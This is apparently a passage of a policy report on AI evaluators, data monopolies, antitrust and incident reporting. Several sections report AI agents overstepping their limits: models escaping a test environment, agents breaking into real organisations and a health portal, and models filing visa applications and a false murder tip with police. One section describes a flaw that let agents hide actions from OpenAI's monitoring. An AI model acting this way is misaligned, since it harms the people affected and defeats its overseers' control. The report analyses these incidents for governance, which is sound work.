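Before 2002, corporate bond buyers often couldn't see what others had just paid for the same bond. FINRA now requires brokers to report their trades to its TRACE service, and it publishes the prices. It has charged professionals about $60 a month per screen for live prices, while individuals can look them up free for personal use. FINRA must file its fees with the SEC. It also delays publishing some details so that rivals can't easily work out who holds a large position. It reports a trade of more than $5 million in a highly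 rated bond first as "5MM+" and releases the exact size about six months later.

Anyone can download and reuse the whole register of Legal Entity Identifiers, the codes for firms that trade derivatives, for free. Each firm pays one of several competing issuers for its code and a yearly renewal, and a committee of regulators oversees the system. The issuers are supposed to charge only enough to recover their costs. A firm can switch issuers without changing its code, a choice CUSIP users don't have.

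Many firms stop renewing once they no longer need the code, so part of the register is out of date. This would be a bigger problem for an AI register, because hospitals might still be running a model after its developer had stopped paying. A one-time fee at registration would work better than a yearly one, provided the law requires developers to report changes.

### Restraints for an AI data provider

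These cases suggest six restraints on a monopoly provider of AI data. They don't all work when the monopolist is the government.

| Restraint | How it would work for AI data | Use against a government monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Fee approval | The provider files its costs, and a new fee waits for the supervisor's approval | None if the data are free |
| Equal access terms | Any two insurers get the same records at the same time and price | Some: officials couldn't supply only the companies they like |
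| Open licences | Anyone may copy, combine and republish records that aren't sensitive | Strong for published records, because officials can't recall the copies |
| Retendering | Other organisations can bid to run the database every few years | None if civil servants run it; officials could misuse it against a contractor |
| Ban on selling advice | The provider can't sell developers help with passing its evaluations | Little, since agencies rarely sell such advice |
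| Delayed free release | Paying users see routine records first, and everyone sees them after a fixed delay | Strong if a statute sets the date |

Fee approval depends on what the supervisor compares the fee with. The $16 million database in the pricing example breaks even at $20,000 a user. At $30,000 it would have 700 users and take in $21 million, $5 million more than it costs. A supervisor who saw the accounts would notice the surplus, but one who only checked that private data firms charged $35,000 would probably approve the fee.

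Retendering threatens the provider only if a new operator can take over the records, the codes and the software, so the contract should give the government ownership of all three. Otherwise the incumbent will be the only serious bidder. Even if the government owns them, a new operator needs time to learn how to judge incidents, so changing operators every year would do more harm than good.

Delaying free access is more suitable for bond trade data than for safety warnings. A hospital that can't afford a subscription shouldn't have to wait six months to learn that its model misreads drug doses. The provider should therefore release serious warnings to everyone immediately and apply only a short delay to routine records.

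### When the monopolist is the government

A public body that gives its data away can't overcharge, but officials can withhold the data, cut the body's funding or use its records against a company they dislike. CAISI has already had to stop publishing its assessments. A fixed release date would make results harder to withhold, though officials could still classify an embarrassing one. Judges can already inspect withheld documents in private under the Freedom of Information Act. A law on AI data could similarly let an independent inspector review a sample of the classified results and report how many should have been public.

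None of the six restraints requires Congress to fund the database. Open licences let volunteers keep the old records online, as people prepared to do when funding for the CVE list nearly lapsed, but volunteers can't compel developers to send new reports. A levy paid directly to the collector would better protect the database against a loss of funding.

Officials could use the records for political ends without publishing or withholding anything, so preventing this needs a separate rule. US law lets the Census Bureau use people's answers only for statistics, and an employee who discloses them can go to prison. An AI law could similarly bar officials from using a developer's incident reports in unrelated disputes, such as one over a defence contract. Congress could later suspend that protection, as it did with the census rule in 1942. The bureau then gave other agencies information about Japanese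 Americans.

### Antitrust and safety cooperation

A common data body needs rival developers to share information and agree on standards, and both can raise problems under American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

The risk depends on what developers share. If one lab tells another how somebody defeated its model's safeguards, that is of little use for fixing prices. Release dates, customer lists and computing capacity are much riskier to share. A rival that knew how much computing power a developer had booked for the spring could guess when its next model was due, and might put off a price cut until then.

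An agreement to hold back models until they pass a common test is riskier still, because customers would have to wait for better products. A court might accept the agreement as a way of improving quality, but developers can't count on safety as a defence, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings.

Companies can also use a standard to keep out a competitor. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the manufacturers could be liable under antitrust law. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote a standard through SAFA that open-weight models couldn't meet, the developers of those models might bring a similar case.

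Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination in the law setting up an industry regulator. Until then, Thomas's proposed voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act would give participants a defence against antitrust claims, provided the attorney general first finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. The agreement would probably be the quickest way to protect companies, but their protection would depend on the president.

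Existing antitrust exemptions cover only part of the problem. Congress passed a law in 2015 that let companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, but it didn't cover incidents such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice. A 2004 law limits the damages that standards organisations can owe, provided their procedures are open and balance different interests. It doesn't protect the companies that take part, so it might help SAFA but not its founders.

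A new exemption could cover incident facts and test methods but not prices, customers or computing capacity. Any joint delay of a release should need the supervisor's approval and have an end date, so that a safety pause couldn't become a cartel. Until Congress acts, an intermediary of the kind Ball proposes could reduce the risk if it removed commercial details before warning other developers about a failure.

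## Who pays the evaluator and whether it changes the findings

Fair prices and open access don't help a hospital if the evaluator has softened the findings. An evaluator that depends on a developer for fees, access to models and repeat business has a reason to soften them, even if nobody at the developer asks. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report to publish has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

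Suppose an evaluator expects $1 million of profit from future work for a developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that work by 30 percentage points. Being harsh then costs the evaluator $300,000 on average. A false clean report could cost it a licence worth $4 million, but if the chance of discovery is only 5 percent, the average cost is $200,000, so the evaluator loses less by being lenient. A reformer could reverse this by taking away the developer's power to drop the evaluator, which removes the $300,000 cost, or by checking more of the evaluator's work. If the chance of discovery rose to 20 percent, being lenient would cost $800,000 on average.

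### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that such reforms work comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions in three seasons and report to the state regulator. Existing safeguards required auditors to get a new certificate every two years and limited them to three consecutive years at the same plant. Auditors could also lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. Yet plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

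Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants, most of them textile factories, that were subject to the private-auditor rule in two industrial regions. They randomly selected half the plants for treatment and assigned each of those an auditor at random. These auditors received a flat rate of about $900 from a central pool, while the other plants reported paying an average of about $480. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

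Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked some of the ordinary plants without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors of ordinary plants falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. The treatment cut false reports by about 80 percent.

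Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they too reported fewer readings within the legal limit at the treatment plants, which could neither choose nor pay them, than at the control plants. The improvement therefore didn't come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

The treatment plants also polluted less than the control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty control plants inflate that figure, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Plants had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10 percent of them in the year before the experiment. An AI developer that faces no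 penalty for a bad evaluation would have less reason to respond.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but there was no control group whose auditors were randomly assigned and received no bonus. The study also doesn't show whether central payment would work without the checks.

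AI evaluators would find the checks hardest to copy. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same instruments, and a second AI evaluator could rerun a fixed set of tests on the same model version if the developer kept it available. But two careful evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer, and their disagreement wouldn't show that either had been lenient.

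### What a third rating agency did

Credit ratings are a useful test of whether competition keeps evaluators honest. The company that issues a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Before the 2008 crash, a bank that couldn't get a top rating for its mortgage securities from one agency could try another.

In a 2011 article, the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn compared industries and years in which Fitch, a third rating agency, had taken a larger or smaller share of ratings from Standard & Poor's and Moody's. Where Fitch's share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings tracked bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well. Fitch didn't gain customers at random, so something else may explain part of the difference. Still, supporters of competing evaluators hope for the opposite result.

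One explanation is that an agency protects its reputation to earn future profits, and a new competitor reduces those profits. In the earlier example, if competition cut the value of the licence from $4 million to $2 million, a false clean report would cost the evaluator only $100,000 on average.

Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies that suggest payment is the problem. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them.

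Rating agencies get regular feedback on their ratings because some bonds default every year. Serious AI failures are rarer, so a lenient AI evaluator could go unnoticed for much longer. The comparison with rating agencies is weaker for evaluators that developers don't pay, including several of the best-known ones.

### Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath

Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI evaluators, so the direct evidence consists of individual cases. In April 2025, researchers from several universities and the AI developer Cohere published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper criticising Chatbot Arena, the public ranking that later became the company Arena. Cohere had its own models in the ranking. The researchers found that Arena had let a few large developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released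 Llama 4.

Testing many versions raises a developer's best score even if the versions are all equally good. If each score has a random error of about 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions will on average score about 20 points too high. New votes on the released model would shrink the error, but by then the developer would already have had publicity for the inflated score.

Arena's operators replied that the study contained errors and that they had published their policy on private testing a year earlier. They argued that letting one developer submit more versions than its rivals isn't unfair, since the rivals could submit more too, but they agreed to change how they choose which models voters see. Earlier that month, they had tightened their rules after Meta took second place with a version customised for conversation, which differed from the one it released.

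Arena didn't yet sell evaluations in April 2025, so evaluation fees can't explain the policy. It did need developers to keep submitting new models, because a ranking without the latest ones would lose its visitors. Arena now also earns most of its income from developers, which gives it more reason to please them.

The AI developer OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems built by the nonprofit research group Epoch AI. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and admitted it should have negotiated harder for openness.

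When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 percent of the problems. OpenAI had reported a higher score, but it had used a different version and more computing power, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating. Epoch published a result that embarrassed its funder, which counts in Epoch's favour. But a hospital that read only the December announcement would have had no warning that OpenAI had paid for the test its model took.

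Epoch AI relies mainly on donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, in October 2026. Coefficient Giving also gave $70,000 for FrontierMath in March 2025. A developer can't threaten to withdraw that money, though the donor could decline to renew it.

### METR refuses developers' money

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, takes no money from the companies it evaluates and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. According to CNBC, it didn't accept payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) names Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation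 and Pew Charitable Trusts among its funders.

Developers still give METR free use of their models, including the roughly $400,000 of computing credits it used in the Hugging Face case. Adan and colleagues count a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, unlike a philanthropic grant, which they count as controlled by the evaluator because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period.

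Donors can have conflicts of interest too. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays, without checking it, a claim that some of METR's funding traces back to Anthropic shares given away by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz says the shares are all in a foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving says the organization didn't receive them. METR could make such disputes easier to settle by publishing its large donors' holdings in the companies it evaluates.

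METR's work suggests that refusing fees leaves an evaluator free to criticise. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, published a summary of their review of OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

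OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. The review is one case, and nobody knows what a paid evaluator would have written about the same evidence.

### Access and the right to publish

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models and internal records. The terms of this access varied widely in 2026. For a report early that year on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR let each company approve which of its non-public evidence would appear, but gave none of them editorial control.

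OpenAI set stricter terms for that summer's review of its monitoring. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. According to The Straits Times, both had an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it removed. An insurer reading the summary couldn't judge the evidence behind it.

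Anthropic offered better terms in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees got office space, company computers and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The six can publish without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions to protect information such as customer data and model design details.

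In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says Apollo's terms let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

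These terms are much better than the summer's, but either company could decline to renew the contracts they depend on. An evaluator that wants good access to the next model has much the same reason to be lenient as one that wants another fee.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees, who know which records exist and where to find them. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

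Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him, verbally and without details, was how he communicated with METR. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He took this to mean he was accused of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. The three researchers' letter to OpenAI says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

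OpenAI rejects this account. In a 9 October statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company says its investigation found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter describes. It also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups.

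OpenAI hasn't published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, and the November agreement is evidence against that. Even if all three researchers broke the rules, the dismissals could make evaluations worse, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong will probably tell evaluators less, to be safe.

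### A compulsory pooled fund

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators but says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to CNBC. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for such a pool. All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so their field would gain work from the plan.

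A law would make developers pay an evaluation fee in advance, scaled to how much work their models required. Companies that use AI in their own products would contribute later. An oversight body would decide which IVOs were qualified, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the money and assign the work.

For each evaluation, IVOs would submit a plan naming the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they needed. A committee would discard plans that weren't good enough before comparing prices. The developer could object to an IVO that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't choose a replacement. The administrator would pay the IVO as it completed each stage, whatever it found. IVOs couldn't sell the developer advice on fixing problems they found.

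The plan would give outsiders more information than most current arrangements do. The developer and the oversight body would receive the full report, and insurers would receive the findings relevant to the systems they cover. The public would get a statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits.

Kalkar and colleagues base the compulsory fee partly on two American precedents: the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and the fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 for the review of new medicines. Neither is a precedent for assigning private evaluators.

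| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting oversight board | Listed companies and brokers pay the board a compulsory fee | Each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, whom the board inspects |
| US drug approval | Drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration a compulsory fee | The agency uses its own staff |
| British "skilled person" reviews of financial firms | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm |
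| Gujarat experiment | A central pool | The researchers, at random |

The accounting board's fee pays for supervising auditors, so a similar fee for AI would not solve the problem of developers paying their own evaluators. Duflo and colleagues note that in 2002 three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted Congress to go further and make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't. Drug fees pay for the review itself, but the companies run the clinical trials that the agency reviews. Congress also has to renew the fees every five years, after the agency negotiates review-time targets with the industry. Companies can therefore influence how the reviewer works even when they are required to pay.

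Gujarat is the only one of these cases in which someone other than the party being evaluated both paid and assigned the private evaluators. The evidence is encouraging, but the experiment lasted two years and the researchers assigned the evaluators themselves.

The fund wouldn't need to be very large. If a dozen developers each needed four evaluations a year, and each evaluation cost $1 million for the work and $400,000 for computing power, the total would be about $67 million a year. METR secured commitments for slightly more than that in six months. A levy on computing providers of the size Thomas proposed could also cover the total several times over.

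### Who picks the administrator

Kalkar and colleagues bar both developers and IVOs from governing the administrator, and want a publicly accountable body to approve its budget and fees. They don't say who would appoint the administrator. If the president or a supervisor under the president's control made the appointment, the White House could have a lenient evaluator assigned to a company it favoured and a hostile one to a company it disliked. If the industry made the appointment, developers would collectively regain the choice of evaluator that the fund was meant to take from them.

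Giving the administrator fewer decisions to make is a good way to reduce this danger. A public lottery among qualified IVOs, as in Gujarat, would be hard to rig. However, Scholl objects that an evaluator with guaranteed work has no commercial reason to improve. The committee in Kalkar and colleagues' plan would instead reward IVOs whose earlier work had passed quality reviews, but that requires judgement, which someone could influence.

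Giving IVOs more lottery entries when their past findings held up under repeat testing could combine the two methods. The fund's design includes a protected reserve for repeat evaluations, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto. The administrator could use the reserve to recheck a random 20 percent of evaluations, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

A lottery needs enough evaluators to draw from, though. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and perhaps only two or three organisations could carry out some specialised tests. Infobae reports that several of METR's staff used to work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would therefore shrink the pool further. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training and new evaluators, but this would take some years to help.

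### Access after central assignment

If a central body assigned evaluators, they would no longer fear losing a contract, and the fund could pay for computing power in place of free credits. But the developer would still hold the model and the internal records, and could be slow to hand them over.

Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes over access to an arbitration authority with binding powers. The developer could offer alternative evidence, and the arbitrator would decide whether it was good enough. If important material were still missing, the IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding records.

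Both ideas are sensible, but they need deadlines and penalties. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release new models about every two months. An arbitration that took three months would therefore often concern a model that the developer had already replaced. A finding of insufficient evidence also needs to have consequences for the developer. For example, a regulator could bar the model's release, or an insurer could refuse to cover it. Otherwise, a developer that expected a bad result would do better to withhold the evidence.

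An arbitrator can order a developer to produce a log, but only if the evaluator knows to ask for it, and often an employee has to mention the log first. The law that created the fund should therefore state what employees may tell an assigned evaluator and protect them from dismissal for doing so.

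## Whether companies will report incidents candidly

Evaluators see only the records they know to ask for, so outsiders often learn of an AI failure only if the developer reports it. The most useful report explains what failed, which safeguard should have stopped it and what the engineers knew at the time. Other developers can use those details to avoid the same failure. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a plaintiff or prosecutor can also use them to show what the company knew and when.

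OpenAI's disclosure of an incident in July 2026 helped a rival find its own failures but brought OpenAI mostly bad publicity. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic began searching its own test transcripts two days later, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress. A week after that, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins at three real organisations, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months, and encouraged other labs to run similar searches.

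Lawsuits are a bigger worry. A company's written record of harm can become evidence against it, as McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar cases were pending. Many companies therefore log complaints and bugs without calling them incidents. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, advises them to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements. That may keep an investigation confidential, because attorney–client privilege lets a company withhold legal advice from its opponents. But a company usually loses the privilege if it shows the advice to outsiders, so other developers learn little from incidents handled this way.

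A law can protect incident reports, but how well that works depends on who receives them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems succeed at both punishing companies and gathering lessons from incidents, because people who expect a fine stay quiet. In one survey they cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers couldn't demand the report. But punishment can also be useful. After states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1 percent, possibly because firms took more care.

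### NASA, INPO and the Patient Safety Organizations

Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can report their own mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, removes names from the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which does, generally can't use a report to punish the person who filed it. A pilot who files within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim, and anyone can search a public database of them for free.

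Copying this system is difficult. American railways tried, with NASA again collecting the reports, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought the programme didn't work. AI engineers would also have less reason to report than pilots, who file partly to protect their licences. Engineers have no licence to protect and may lose their jobs for talking to outsiders. Labour unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions.

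The nuclear industry reports incidents to a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which it created after Three Mile Island. Every company that runs an American reactor belongs to INPO. Members send it reports of equipment failures and near misses, and it sends the lessons to the other plants. Its inspectors also grade each plant about every two years and give the grade to the company's chief executive. Event reports stay within the industry, so outsiders can't easily compare their number with the number NASA receives.

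INPO relies more on confidentiality agreements than on a special statute. It gave some of its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the agency not publish them, and a public-interest group sued to get them. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that an agency may withhold business information that a company supplied voluntarily and wouldn't normally publish. The ruling doesn't stop an injured person from demanding the same reports in a lawsuit.

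Like nuclear power, AI has few companies, and all of them would suffer if one caused a disaster. But nuclear plants have little reason to fear losing customers to each other, while an AI developer's incident report may show competitors what its next model can do. INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety body, also has a strong regulator behind it, which requires plants to report serious events and publishes those reports. AI's nearest equivalent to INPO is an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' voluntary group, to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it is unclear how the companies use this agreement.

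A 2005 law lets hospitals report errors to private Patient Safety Organizations, of which the federal government lists roughly a hundred. Reports prepared for these organisations are privileged, so plaintiffs can't obtain them in most lawsuits, and anyone who improperly discloses one can be fined. Patients can still get their medical records. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59 percent of general hospitals worked with such an organisation. Nobody has a complete count of the reports, because the organisations don't have to send them to the national database, which didn't publish any figures until 2019.

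The hospital system shows that legal protection doesn't require a single public collector. Congress attached the privilege to the report, so it applies whichever listed organisation receives it. However, this arrangement slows learning nationally, because two hospitals with the same problem may report it to different organisations. A privilege also needs limits. Florida's supreme court ruled in 2017 that hospitals couldn't use the federal privilege to withhold incident records that state law requires. Without a similar limit, an AI developer could withhold its only account of an accident by putting it in a privileged file.

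### The AI reporting rules

None of the AI rules in force combines a broad definition of an incident, a duty to report and protection from lawsuits. The table shows the rules as of 5 December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What a developer reports | To whom, and how soon | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, catastrophic harm, and some deception of the developer | Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
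| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The same events as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | The office's yearly report |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Due to apply from August 2026 under the original timetable | Serious harm from high-risk systems | National authorities, within 2 to 15 days | No general duty to publish reports |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | In a House committee | Loss of control, theft of model weights, dangerous capabilities and near misses | Commerce Department, within 7 days | Nothing |
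| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | Control incidents and near misses | NIST and the National Security Agency | Whatever the developer shares |

California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but a plaintiff can still ask for them in court. The state's definition of an incident is also narrow, excluding deception during a test designed to provoke it. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's reporting deadlines depend on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other cases. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, which are the systems covered by the incident-reporting rules in Article 73 of the AI Act.

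The federal bill offers the strongest protection. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in court. A plaintiff could still prove the same facts from the model's logs or a witness. A developer that failed to report could pay up to $2 million for each day it was in violation. This is a good combination because it penalizes failure to report while limiting the legal risk of reporting.

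The bill goes too far in also barring governments from using the reports to regulate the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger to national security or public safety. If ten reports described the same fault, officials could act on the danger but might struggle to cite the reports in support of a permanent rule. The Commerce Department would tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about each report, but it wouldn't have to publish even a yearly total, so insurers and hospitals would learn nothing from the reports.

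The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), and two Democrats joined the bill's Republican sponsor in August, according to PolicyRisk. The FRONTIER Act, which is before the same committee, would also require incident reports. It would override the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. If Congress passed the Act and a court then struck down its reporting requirement, developers might have no American reporting law to follow.

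In the meantime, three federal agencies have supplied definitions. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for companies that train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the two main terms. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set. A "control near-miss" stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so they don't count.

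NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA want developers to notify the people affected, meet any legal duty to report to CISA, and then volunteer further details to NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says developers should also inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The agencies ask for logs, transcripts and an analysis of what went wrong, but the document doesn't mention legal privilege. A cautious lawyer would probably advise a company to keep the records and volunteer as little as possible.

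### Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on outside websites during tests. In one test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy didn't load, so the model found the real form and submitted it. The State Department said it had received 20 visa applications from Anthropic's models, all incomplete, and had processed none. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while Hoefer gives only the months. If PJ Media has the year right, most of the applications went undisclosed for more than a year.

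In another test, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a Philadelphia police website that asks for tips about unsolved murders. It submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). The site's spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

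California's law didn't require a report of the visa applications or the police tip, because nobody was hurt and the models didn't deceive Anthropic in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The EU's definition wouldn't have covered them either. Hoefer notes that the visa applications look like control incidents under the October practices, but the agencies published those practices a week later. The federal bill might have covered the applications as attempts to get around safeguards. It might have missed the police tip, because it would apply only to models that the Commerce Department considered a significant risk, and Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models.

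The next table follows the police tip. The first four rows are hypothetical.

| Recipient | What it would have learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| A body like NASA's | How the model went wrong, without the company's name, if an employee filed a report | Soon after 28 September |
| A body like INPO | The company and the cause, and possibly that nobody was searching these transcripts | Soon after 28 September, or earlier if inspectors had spotted the gap |
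| A private body like a Patient Safety Organization | A full, privileged account, which other developers' organisations might not see | Soon after 28 September |
| Commerce Department, under the federal bill | The facts and the suspected cause, if the bill covered the model | By 5 October |
| Philadelphia police | That the tip was false and came from an automated test | 7 October |
| The public | Anthropic's account, which didn't name the organisations affected, and a police statement | 9 October |

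Anthropic noticed nothing for the first 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police. A promise of confidentiality can't shorten that part of the delay. A tighter deadline can't either, because deadlines generally run from the day the developer learns of the event. A developer that never searches its transcripts has little to report. Inspections like INPO's are the most promising remedy, since an inspector can ask how often a company searches. A law could also require regular searches, though automated ones won't find everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

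The police called the delay unacceptable, and a system that told only NASA or INPO would not have warned them any sooner. A confidential system therefore needs a separate duty to notify whoever the model affected. OpenAI was slow too, taking 84 days to tell Australia that an agent had broken into a government health portal, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by a co-founder of a security company. The White House's AI task force responded to Anthropic's disclosures by calling immediate notification "not optional", but according to PJ Media it named no penalty. On 15 October the press reported that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, would design the reporting process.

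### Near misses and the flood of reports

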